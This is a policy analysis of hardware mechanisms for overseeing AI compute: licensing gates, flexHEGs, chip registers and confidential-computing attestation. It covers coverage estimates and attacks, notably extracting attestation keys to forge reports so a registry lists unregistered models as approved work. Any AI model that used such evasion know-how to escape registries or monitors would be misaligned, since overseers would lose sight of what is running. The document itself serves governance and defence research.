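An interlock has to encrypt data that leaves the enclosure, since otherwise someone could read or alter it on the way. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption and authentication take about 75 operations per byte, and compare this with the 2 × 10¹⁵ operations an H100 can perform each second. The cost depends on which connection the interlock guards:

| Connection | Traffic per second | Encryption work as a share of the H100's arithmetic |
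|---|---|---|
| PCIe, towards the host and network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |
| NVLink, between GPUs | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |

Dedicated circuits can do the encryption more efficiently, and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs already have them for NVLink. Encryption may therefore add little overhead.

The overhead of inspection is harder to estimate. Ansari says no published work has addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. Recomputing samples also takes computing power. To keep up with just one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip, the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. It would also have to keep pace with each new generation of accelerators, since a slow interlock would delay all the traffic passing through it. Petrie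 and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate an extra cost of 1–2%, and perhaps 5% to satisfy a regulation.

A flexHEG does a complicated check in one place, instead of the simple check that off-switches repeat in thousands of places. Its software would have to handle new model designs, new ways of dividing work between chips and new number formats. If it made a mistake, the guarantee processor could halt a legitimate training run on 100,000 accelerators or let an unregistered one through.

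### A licence with a model and a budget

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) proposes a licence with four fields: a model identifier, a compute budget, a period of validity and a policy. The device halts when the budget or the period runs out. A registration has no compute budget, but it does include the responsible party and the permitted hardware, which would be easy to add to the licence.

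People vote on the budget by contributing money to one of two funds, one for running an agent and one for stopping it. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favours many small contributors over one rich one. In their example, five supporters give 4 units each, for a support of (5 × 2)² = 100, and one objector gives 36 units, for a support of 36. The supporters win by 64, although the objector gave more than their combined 20 units.

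If this margin is above a threshold, the supporting side is large enough and the agent is within certified safety limits, the system issues a licence. The budget is

β = min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻)),

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the support for and against, ρ converts the difference into computation, and Γ is a ceiling that no amount of support can raise. If ρ gave 10 hours of running time per unit, a margin of 64 would release 640 hours. With a ceiling of 500 hours, the agent would get 500. A new vote takes place in each period, so an agent that loses its support also loses its next licence.

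Licences are signed slowly and online but enforced locally as the agent runs, so no request has to wait for the voting system. The budget has to be in units the hardware can measure, such as operations, tokens or running time. Hardware can't measure harm, so Chandra and colleagues leave judging it to auditors or a process like a court.

The proposal is a mathematical model, and its proofs concern the contributors' incentives. It relies on offline licensing and flexHEGs for enforcement and describes them as already prototyping what is needed. This description is too generous, because little of either exists. The proposal also assumes that one agent's consumption is easy to separate from everything else on the device. If the freight agent shares a model server with a thousand others, halting the accelerator when that agent's budget runs out would stop all of them. The server's software would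 have to keep a separate account for each agent, and the chip could not check those accounts by itself.

### From designs to hardware

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system proven in use. It rates on-chip metering, off-switches, flexHEG verification and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", which corresponds to levels 2 and 3. Ansari uses this rating for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Requiring several parties to jointly sign before a training run can start gets the lowest rating, "speculative". Licensing rules that rely on developers' own reports get the highest, since governments can already pass such rules.

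The ratings come from a review of literature published between 2022 and April 2026. Ansari rated the most advanced publicly documented version of each mechanism and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Such reviews can lag behind products. Ansari, for example, repeats a 2025 statement that confidential computing doesn't work across multiple GPUs, although NVIDIA supports this on Hopper and Blackwell.

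Public statements may also understate what manufacturers can do. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises an interview with Bill Foster, an American congressman who co-sponsors a bill to require location checks on advanced AI chips. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Foster, NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. NVIDIA did not comment. Checking a chip's location is much easier than recognising its workload, but the lack of a public prototype is still only limited evidence that NVIDIA could not build one.

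No accelerator maker seems to have announced a compute-licensing product by early December 2026. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. If those estimates were roughly right, the lack of customers or laws demanding such a product has been a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, which can help show what kind of work the chip is doing but doesn't stop it.

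A working device that does refuse jobs appeared in November 2026, at a much smaller scale. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate for an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Normally, software starts such an accelerator by writing settings into its registers, such as the addresses of the inputs and weights and the sizes of the matrices, and the accelerator runs whatever those settings specify. The gate removes software's direct access to the registers. A separate authority encrypts and authenticates the full list of settings for each approved job and gives it a sequence number. The gate checks the whole list, marks the number as used and only then writes the settings itself.

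El-Hadedy tested the gate with a small language model that needs 210 matrix multiplications per pass, each a separate job. In 100 passes, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It released none of the 12,600 altered or 2,100 repeated jobs. Starting a job took about 13 microseconds instead of 3, which added between 0.5% and 1.4% to the accelerator's running time. That excludes the time the authority needed to approve and deliver the job, which El-Hadedy didn't measure. A formal proof covers the gate's release logic for all possible inputs, assuming the cipher works correctly.

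The gate suits a registry because the operator's software can submit a job but can't start it without approval. However, the gate doesn't check the weights. An approved job specifies their memory address and size, so the operator could put a different model of the same shape at that address and the gate would still release the job. A registry would have to add a check on the contents of memory.

It would also have to approve jobs much faster. A model producing 50 tokens a second, at 210 jobs per token, would need 10,500 approvals a second on a single accelerator. No distant registry could do that for millions of chips. The registry would have to approve the workload once and leave a trusted component beside the accelerator to approve individual jobs, which is roughly what a guarantee processor is for. El-Hadedy's accelerator also takes one job at a time from one source, whereas a data-centre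 GPU may run many programs at once.

Building any of this into commercial accelerators would take years. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to 4 years of development by leading chip companies, followed by another 4 years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If a company had started in December 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for flexHEGs built into the accelerator, with 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they are not fully independent.

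The shorter estimate also covers only the time until older chips are no longer useful for developing the most advanced models. That may be soon enough for a limit on frontier training, but a registry of every running AI system would take longer, because an H100 that nobody wants for frontier training could still run the freight agent.

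## What the guarantees assume about the machine's owner

Until chips that check their own licences are common, a registry would have to rely mostly on attestation reports. The key that signs those reports is inside a machine that somebody else owns, and whether the owner can get at the key depends on which attacks the manufacturer designed the machine to withstand. Manufacturers describe this in a threat model, which lists who might attack, what access they have, and which attacks the product isn't meant to stop.

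### Who the manufacturers had in mind

Confidential computing assumes an attacker who may control the host's whole operating system, usually a cloud provider's dishonest administrator or someone who has broken into the provider's systems. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) says the aim is to remove service providers and their administrators from the parties a customer must trust.

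The guarantees are weaker against physical attacks. According to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, NVIDIA meant to stop "basic physical attacks", such as connecting a commercial analyser between the server and the GPU to record the traffic. "Sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service are out of scope. A RAND report quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the H100's security features don't protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack.

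Buyers can easily miss these exclusions. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, found confusing, misleading or false assurances about the technology from several well-known companies and more than a dozen other organisations. NVIDIA itself had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers." A legislator who believed that claim might base a registration law on a guarantee that the manufacturers don't give.

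For most tenants the exclusion is tolerable. Large cloud providers guard their buildings closely, and a technician who tampered with a server would risk being seen. A registry has a harder problem:

| | Tenant renting a server | Registry overseeing an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | A dishonest administrator or an intruder | The owner |
| Physical access | Brief, with colleagues and cameras nearby | Private, for as long as the owner keeps the machine |
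| Machines to practise on | Few, and other customers are using them | As many as the owner can buy |
| What the attacker wants | The tenant's data | To run other software without the registry noticing |

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects to excluding physical attacks from the guarantees, because physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to defend against. The objection seems a little harsh for tenants of large cloud providers, who get real protection from remote intruders. It is right for a registry, because an attacker with physical access is the one a registry most needs to worry about.

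### The 2025 finding and the manufacturers' replies

In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could obtain attestation keys from current server processors. The attack also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*).

The manufacturers mostly responded by citing their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs. That advice is reasonable for a cloud provider, but when the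 machine's owner is the attacker, the attacker is also in charge of the physical controls.

Intel has not closed the gap because, according to a spokesman, fully addressing physical attacks on memory would involve significant trade-offs in the total cost of ownership. Intel's technical paper on memory protection (Intel, 2026) lists protection against software attacks for confidentiality, integrity (detecting altered data) and replay (detecting old data that someone has put back). Against physical attacks, it lists only "partial" confidentiality, partial or no integrity protection depending on the mode, and no replay protection in either mode.

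AMD has since done more about physical attacks than its first reply suggested. In December 2025 it issued fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that flaw outside the threat model too. AMD's feature list for its newest server processors, the EPYC 9006 series, includes "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" but doesn't name the attacks. According to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026), the first servers with these processors were due in the last quarter of 2026. The series also introduces an attestable manufacturing history for each chip, which could help a registry spot a chip with a suspicious origin, but not one that its owner tampered with after delivery.

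### What a forged report would do to a registry

Suppose an operator has registered a translation model on 1,000 servers but wants to run an unregistered model on them. If the operator has extracted the attestation key from a processor, it can sign a report containing any measurements, and it knows from its own registration which ones the registry expects. The signature is genuine, the nonce is new, and the GPU reports can also be genuine, since only the CPU's report identifies the workload. The registry therefore records 1,000 translation servers while the GPUs run the unregistered model.

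The researchers demonstrated something close to this on a copy of a real system. According to Goodin, they forged attestations for dstack, a tool for running confidential applications. The forged attestations certified that a workload had run under Intel's and NVIDIA's protection. The researchers didn't need to own a GPU because they used valid reports from other people's GPUs.

A false registry entry does more damage than a missing one. If a known server sends no report, the registry's operators have a reason to investigate. But if the freight company's staff were searching for copies of their agent's model, they would skip a server listed as translating documents.

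Short leases don't help, since an operator with the key can sign a new false report at every renewal. Key release fails too, because a broker that accepted a forged report would release the key to a model's weights, and later revocation wouldn't get the weights back. The researchers showed that an operator with an extracted key could similarly join BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks of cryptocurrency transactions, and obtain its configuration secrets. Chip-level licences would be more secure, because an operator couldn't use a forged report as a licence. But if the registry renewed licences based on reports about past work, the operator could forge those reports.

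One extracted key may also work for many machines. Goodin reports that a key from an Intel processor lets even a server with another company's processor pass as one that Intel's technology protects. An operator could buy one server, extract its key and use that key to sign reports for a warehouse full of others. If the certificate behind each report identifies a single processor, a registry can limit the damage by accepting only one server's worth of GPUs per certificate. An operator with 1,000 servers would then need 1,000 keys, which would take much more work and be harder to hide.

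A report forged with a stolen key keeps passing verification until someone revokes the key, and nobody can detect the theft from the signature. The revocation also has to reach the verifier, and Nertney warns that a verifier at a site without an internet connection may be using an out-of-date revocation list. The manufacturer cannot simply revoke every key that an owner might have extracted, because that would cut off several generations of processors, nearly all of them in honest use.

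### Evidence of tampering

A registry could rely on a good chance of detecting tampering afterwards instead of requiring chips that no owner could break into. Similarly, a paper seal on a door won't keep anyone out, but an intruder can't easily put it back as it was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for this standard, called tamper evidence, and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors track declared nuclear material and look for signs of diversion, although they can't physically prevent a government from diverting it.

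This could work quite well for accelerators. The registry would record every processor and GPU on delivery to a declared site, and accept reports only from that hardware. Secret Network, a blockchain service, similarly limited its network to a list of known machines and stopped admitting new ones after an earlier physical attack. Inspectors would then open a random sample of servers. If they found tampering, the registry would revoke the server's key and search the owner's other sites.

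Inspecting a random sample of servers works well against large-scale cheating. If an owner has tampered with 50 of its 1,000 servers and inspectors examine 60 at random, they have about a 96% chance of choosing at least one of the 50. If the owner has tampered with only one, the chance falls to 6%. The limit of one server per certificate is therefore very important, because without it an owner could cheat on a large scale by tampering with a single server.

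The calculation assumes, however, that an inspector can tell when someone has tampered with a server. Goodin reports that the researchers' equipment doesn't have to stay connected afterwards, so an inspector might see nothing unusual. Numbered seals on server cases would help, but technicians open servers to replace failed parts, so somebody would have to witness each repair. The sealed enclosures proposed for flexHEGs would go further by wiping their secrets when someone breaks in. Their designers say that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

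Knowing where the hardware is would make inspection easier. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that a user can't tell whether a server is in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement." His team proposed adding a location check to attestation. One method is to send the chip a challenge and time its reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen reference servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

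A location check with a radius of 150 kilometres can't distinguish a declared data centre from a warehouse across town. The reply also shows where the key is, which is normally where the chip is, but an owner who had extracted the key could answer from the right city while the chip ran somewhere else. Location checks are useful against smuggling and careless record-keeping, but they can't locate a chip whose key has been extracted.

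Penalties would have to provide most of the deterrence, because an attack that needs less than $1,000 of equipment is unlikely to put off an owner by its price. Suppose a company would save $5 million by running unregistered work and has a 10% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $50 million for cheating to lose money on average. If inspections raised the chance of being caught to 50%, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

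### Companies, criminals and states

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides potential cheaters into commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. Ansari expects companies to mainly attack software, such as by exploiting weak firmware or disguising their workloads, and expects physical attacks only from the other two groups. The 2025 finding casts doubt on whether companies are less capable of physical attacks, because any company that runs servers can afford the equipment. But companies have more to lose. Several engineers would probably have to know about the tampering, and any of them could report it.

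| Owner | Remote reports alone | Reports from known hardware and sites, with inspection and revocation | The same, with hardware that reliably shows tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding company | Expose mistakes and discourage casual cheating | Deter deliberate cheating in most cases | Deter nearly all of it |
| Criminal group | Little deterrence | Stop its own machines from passing as registered, but not from running | Also make it risky to tamper with machines at declared sites |
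| State | Little deterrence | Deter some cheating, if the state admits inspectors | Deter large-scale tampering, unless the state has compromised the supply chain |

If chips run without a licence, a criminal group with its own accelerators may not need to forge attestation reports, because it can leave its machines unregistered and send none. Forgery becomes worthwhile when a report would give the group access to something, such as the key to a licensed model or a connection to other companies' systems. A list of known hardware is a good defence in that case, because the group's own processors wouldn't be on it. The group could still rent a server from a listed provider, but the provider's staff would then control physical access, which is the situation confidential computing was designed for.

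States have specialised laboratories and might also order a reputable cloud provider to attack its own machines, although Goodin says it isn't clear whether a valid subpoena could compel this. Ansari is somewhat reassured by scale, since even a state could hardly alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. The argument from scale holds well for off-switches, where an attacker has to defeat each chip separately, but is weaker for attestation, where one key might serve many machines.

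*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could probably get around verification that relies on the chips, or on devices attached to them, until research and infrastructure advance substantially. It therefore adds separate sources of evidence, such as whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop with hardware security researchers, lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

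Current attestation is probably adequate for a company that intends to comply and needs to catch its own mistakes, such as a forgotten copy or an unapproved update. It is also adequate for checking a cloud provider's customers if the provider is honest and keeps them away from the hardware. If an AI company has a strong motive to cheat, a registry would also need inspections and serious penalties. When criminals or states own the machines, a valid report is only weak evidence of what is running.

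A realistic trial could change this judgement. An independent team could take 100 current servers, including some with AMD's new processors, and spend a year and perhaps $1 million attacking 20 of them with the access an owner would have, trying to get false reports past a test registry. Inspectors who didn't know which 20 had been attacked would then examine all 100. If the team couldn't forge a report, attestation would deserve much more trust, even when the owner has a motive to cheat. If the team succeeded but the inspectors identified nearly all the affected servers, with few false alarms, a registry could rely on tamper evidence at sites open to inspection.

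Attestation would no longer be adequate even for an honest company's servers if someone found a way to extract keys from current processors over a network. An intruder could then use those keys to forge the servers' reports.

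## How much hardware can attest

Even if attestation reports are trustworthy, a registration rule works only on machines where the hardware supports attestation, the operator has turned it on, and somebody checks the report before a job starts. Many accelerators cannot produce a report, and operators leave attestation switched off on many that can.

### The coverage formula

Coverage is the share of computing capacity on which somebody enforces the registration rule. It is the product of three shares:

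coverage = capable × enabled × enforced

- **Capable** is the share of all capacity whose hardware supports attestation.
- **Enabled** is the share of capable capacity on which the operator has switched it on.
- **Enforced** is the share of enabled capacity on which somebody checks the report before work starts, and refuses the work if the check fails.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 identical accelerators. If 80% of them are capable of attestation, half of those have it enabled, and the rule is in force on 90% of the enabled ones, coverage is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36%. Of the 64,000 accelerators not covered, 20,000 can't attest, 40,000 have the feature off, and 4,000 send reports that nobody acts on.

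Each share is a percentage of the capacity left after applying the previous one. If a survey found that half of all capacity had attestation switched on, that figure would already exclude hardware that cannot attest, so multiplying it by 80% would exclude that hardware twice.

In this example, turning on attestation wherever the hardware supports it would raise coverage to 72% without buying new chips. Enforcing the rule on every enabled machine would raise it only to 40%, and making every machine capable would raise it to 45%.

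The enforced share is currently zero for a registry of AI workloads, because nobody runs one. Companies check attestation reports for their own purposes, such as releasing keys, but there seems to be no public figure for how much capacity runs in confidential mode. Only the capable share can be roughly estimated.

### Which accelerators support attestation

An accelerator needs help from its host to prove which workload it is running, so whether it can do so depends on the server it is installed in. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported confidential computing on Hopper GPUs, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a less powerful server card. The host had to be an Intel machine with TDX or an AMD machine with SEV-SNP. The supported Hopper GPUs included the H800 and H20, which NVIDIA made for China under American export rules. NVIDIA did not list the A100, from the generation before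 Hopper, or its gaming and embedded GPUs. Intel's composite attestation service also lists only Hopper and Blackwell.

According to *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Blackwell GPUs by far most often come in a rack of 72, with one NVIDIA Grace processor for every two GPUs. Grace is an Arm processor, and NVIDIA's August 2025 notes don't list it as a host. NVIDIA advertises its newer Vera Rubin rack as extending confidential computing to the whole rack, which suggests that the Grace racks lack it. A GPU in a Grace rack might still prove its own identity, but without a confidential virtual machine on the host, a registry would have no good evidence of which model the GPU was running.

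Google's TPUs show the same dependence on the host. On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, which AMD calls the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). The accelerator is the existing TPU 8t. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains that the ordinary 8t uses Google's Axion processor as its host, while the 8tx uses AMD EPYC processors. AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. The same TPU chip therefore supports confidential computing with the EPYC host but apparently not with the Axion host.

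The 8tx is too new to matter much. TechRadar found in mid-November that key security details were unpublished and that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching any TPU to a confidential virtual machine. The choice of AMD processor reportedly fits a 2027 qualification schedule, so these systems may be scarce for a while.

*GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes a research prototype in which researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that it doesn't need to trust its host. The accelerator attests to its own firmware, cuts off the host's access to its memory while a model runs, and checks the list of operations before executing them. That last check would be useful for a registry because it would stop a dishonest host from adding operations to an approved model. The design handles only one tenant at a time, and Huawei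 doesn't seem to sell it. But it needed no new hardware, so firmware updates might add these features to some existing chips.

AMD's server processors provide the confidential virtual machine on which other companies' accelerators depend, but it is less clear whether AMD's own Instinct accelerators can produce attestation reports. Honeycomb, one of the earlier designs that Dhar and colleagues compare, is a research system for GPUs that use AMD's programming interface. It attests the monitoring software on the host, not the GPU. Amazon doesn't seem to document attestation reports from its Trainium and Inferentia chips either.

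| Accelerator | Support in late 2026 | Host CPU it requires | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and earlier | Not supported | None qualifies | NVIDIA, Intel |
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | Product | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA Blackwell in standard servers (B200, B300) | Product | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | NVIDIA; NVIDIA's 2026 release notes for the B300 |
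| NVIDIA Blackwell in Grace racks (GB200, GB300) | Apparently not supported as a complete system | Comes with Grace, which isn't a listed host | NVIDIA, Epoch AI |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin rack | Product, for the whole rack | Comes with NVIDIA's Vera | NVIDIA's product page |
| NVIDIA gaming and embedded GPUs | Not listed | None listed | NVIDIA |
| AMD Instinct | Unclear; research design only for GPUs of this type | AMD with SEV, in the research design | Dhar and colleagues |
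| Google TPUs other than the 8tx | Not supported on Google Cloud | None qualifies | TechRadar |
| Google TPU 8tx | Announced product | AMD EPYC, fifth generation | Gibson, TechRadar |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Unclear; no documented equivalent | Unclear | No public documentation known |
| Huawei Ascend | Research prototype on the 910A | Any, since the design doesn't trust the host | Dhar and colleagues |

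Hardware listed as a "product" in this table may still need work before it can attest. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which combinations of GPU, start-up firmware, driver and mode are supported, so an H100 with old firmware may need an update before it can attest. The mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs works only in air-cooled servers with one standard layout.

### Estimating the installed stock

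The share of hardware that can attest depends on how many of each chip exist, and most manufacturers don't publish those numbers. Epoch AI estimates deliveries by model and quarter. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents so that different models can be added together. Its *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s and an A100 as about 0.3.

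Epoch estimates how many GPUs NVIDIA has shipped from the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing. It splits that revenue between models using executives' statements about sales, then divides each part by an estimated price. NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch's method gives 4.3 million and about 2.5 million, which is close for Hopper but about 15% low for Blackwell.

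The other estimates have weaker evidence behind them. Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, so Epoch divides Broadcom's revenue from Google by a chip price estimated from the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies mainly on outside analysts. For Amazon, it first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from other evidence, then adopted the company's own figure of 1.4 million.

Adding up Epoch's quarterly estimates from 2022 to roughly the end of 2025, with the lower Trainium2 count, gives these totals:

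| Chips | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 6.4 | 37% |
| NVIDIA Hopper | 4.6 | 27% |
| NVIDIA A100 and A800 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Google TPUs | 3.1 | 18% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 | 7% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 | 4% |
| Total | 17.3 | 100% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Most of Epoch's individual estimates have a 90% interval whose upper end is about twice its lower end. Epoch counts chips on delivery and doesn't subtract retired ones. It leaves out gaming GPUs and chips sold before 2022.

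Hopper and Blackwell together make up 64% of the total, counting every Blackwell GPU as capable, whatever its host. If four-fifths of Blackwell GPUs are in Grace racks, which is a guess at what "overwhelmingly popular" means, the capable share falls to about 34%. The choice of host processor affects this estimate more than all the uncertainty about AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

These shares are also a year old, and the market changes quickly. Josh You of Epoch reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that TPU deliveries reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's. Those two quarters added about as much TPU capacity as the previous three years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by Josh You, estimates that total sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If 2026 continued that trend,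 the world would end the year with roughly 44 million H100-equivalents, more than half of them less than a year old.

### Will replacement solve the problem?

With growth this fast, a government could require attestation on all new chips and wait for the old ones to stop mattering. The supporting arithmetic is simple. If total capacity doubles every year and all the old chips stay in use, their share shrinks like this:

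| Years from now | Total capacity | Capacity of the old stock | Old stock's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 6.25% |

Growth of 2.5 times a year would shrink the share to 2.6% after four years, but the amount in the third column would stay the same. Even if every Hopper and Blackwell GPU counts as capable, the chips delivered by the end of 2025 include about 6.3 million H100-equivalents that aren't known to support attestation. That is about as much capacity as all the Blackwell GPUs delivered by then.

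A shrinking share is reassuring if the worry is about the largest training runs, which need a good part of the newest hardware, but much less so for a registry of every running AI system. The A100 and its Chinese variant are only 2% of the total above, but by Epoch's figures about a million have been sold since 2022. Dhar and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter model that takes up 8.7 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, which fits easily on any A100. If a model of that size were good enough for the freight company's agent, those chips could hold about a million copies of it without attestation.

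More efficient models also let the old chips do more work without any change to the hardware. Suppose the freight agent's model needs eight A100s today, and developers halve the memory needed for the same quality of work each year. After three years the model would fit on one A100, so a server that once held one copy could hold eight. The halving time is invented, but any improvement of this kind helps.

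Newer chips may have a bigger lead in running agents than the table suggests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. To the extent that the difference comes from newer chips rather than better software, older chips' share of agent work is falling faster than their share of peak arithmetic capacity, although their absolute capacity is unchanged.

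The argument for waiting also depends on new chips being able to attest. Suppose 40% of today's capacity can attest, 60% of all new capacity can, and total capacity doubles every year. After four years, today's 1 unit of capacity has grown to 16, of which 0.4 + 15 × 0.6 = 9.4 units can attest. The share that can attest has risen from 40% to 59%, and it will never pass 60%, however long the registry waits. The capacity that can't attest has grown elevenfold, from 0.6 to 6.6 units. The share therefore depends more on whether Google, Amazon and Huawei build attestation into their next chips than on how quickly owners scrap A100s.

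Owners seem in no hurry to scrap accelerators that lack attestation. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing, so even a slow chip can be worth running. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that those chips stay in its fleet for several years. Epoch puts a typical lifespan at 3 to 6 years. At the upper end, an accelerator made without attestation in December 2026 would still be running in late 2032. That estimate doesn't include the years it takes to design new chips.

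### Unmanaged hardware

Coverage is the share of all machines that are under the rule, so measuring it requires knowing which machines exist. The freight company's contractor could have started the forgotten copy on at least three kinds of unmanaged hardware, meaning hardware that no registry tracks.

The 8-billion-parameter model might be on a workstation in the contractor's office, where a 32-gigabyte gaming GPU could hold it three times over. That workstation wouldn't appear in the freight company's inventory, a cloud provider's inventory, or Epoch's estimates. A law could require owners to declare such machines, but many people would never hear of it, and owners would fail to declare machines they had forgotten.

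Or the contractor might have bought a used server. When a cloud provider replaces its A100s, dealers can resell them, perhaps several times and across borders. The provider's inventory records that the machines have gone, but the new owner may keep no inventory at all. Records of smuggled chips are even less useful, because smugglers have a reason to falsify them. If the used or smuggled chip is an H100, it still has the identity key that NVIDIA burned into it, and a registry would recognise it from an attestation report, but the new owner can choose not to send one.

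The most likely case may be a rented H100 with confidential mode off. The cloud provider knows that it owns the machine and could switch attestation on, but it lacks a reason to. An AI company that runs its own models on its own servers gains little from protecting them from the server's owner, and it would lose features and some speed by doing so.

Some of those lost features matter in everyday work. In the August 2025 release, confidential mode doesn't support NVIDIA's service for letting several programs share a GPU efficiently, and some common ways of preparing the host's memory for fast transfers fail. In the eight-GPU Hopper mode, each encrypted transfer uses up part of a finite supply of numbers, and the application crashes when the supply runs out. Hopper's single-GPU mode can avoid this by changing the encryption keys, but the eight-GPU mode can't, so operators have to restart the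 virtual machine. NVIDIA also doesn't support going back to firmware version 1.7.1 or earlier after moving to 1.8.0 or later, which may make operators hesitate to update.

Intel's attestation client for C also gives an error if one GPU in an eight-GPU server is unsupported, even if the other seven are fine. Because Intel limits each request to eight GPUs, a 72-GPU rack would need at least nine requests, and someone would have to check that they all came from the same rack. These problems are solvable, but each gives operators another reason to leave the feature off until a customer or regulator insists on it.

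### What a register of chips would reveal

A chip register lists hardware, unlike the workload registry, which lists software. It would record each accelerator's maker, model, identifier, owner and declared site, with an update whenever the chip changes owner or is scrapped. Its main use is to compare what manufacturers sold with what owners report having.

Suppose manufacturers report delivering 500,000 accelerators to a country. Owners declare 470,000, and records show 12,000 scrapped and 8,000 legally exported. The remaining 10,000 are unaccounted for. They are only 2% of the deliveries, but they are enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. The register doesn't show whether they are in a warehouse or a secret data centre, or whether a dealer filled in the form incorrectly. But investigators can use it to identify the missing chips' serial numbers and first buyers.

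A register would also let a registry notice when a capable chip hasn't attested this month and ask its owner why. A report from a chip listed as scrapped or as belonging to someone else would be a strong sign of an undeclared sale. Regulators could also measure coverage properly, because the register would provide a count of the hardware, which Epoch has to infer from companies' revenue.

It would be easiest to build for chips with few owners. Google has been the only direct buyer of TPUs, and Amazon makes Trainium for its own cloud, so their records would account for about a quarter of the capacity in the table. But Google now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres, and the business has nearly 100 customers, according to Vahdat (2026) in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

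Old chips would be harder to register reliably. An A100 can't sign a report of its identity, so the register would depend on labels, paperwork and numbers that software can fake. An owner could declare 1,000 A100s, sell 200 of them abroad and keep reporting all 1,000 until an inspector counted them. Hopper and later chips can at least sign a challenge with their own keys.

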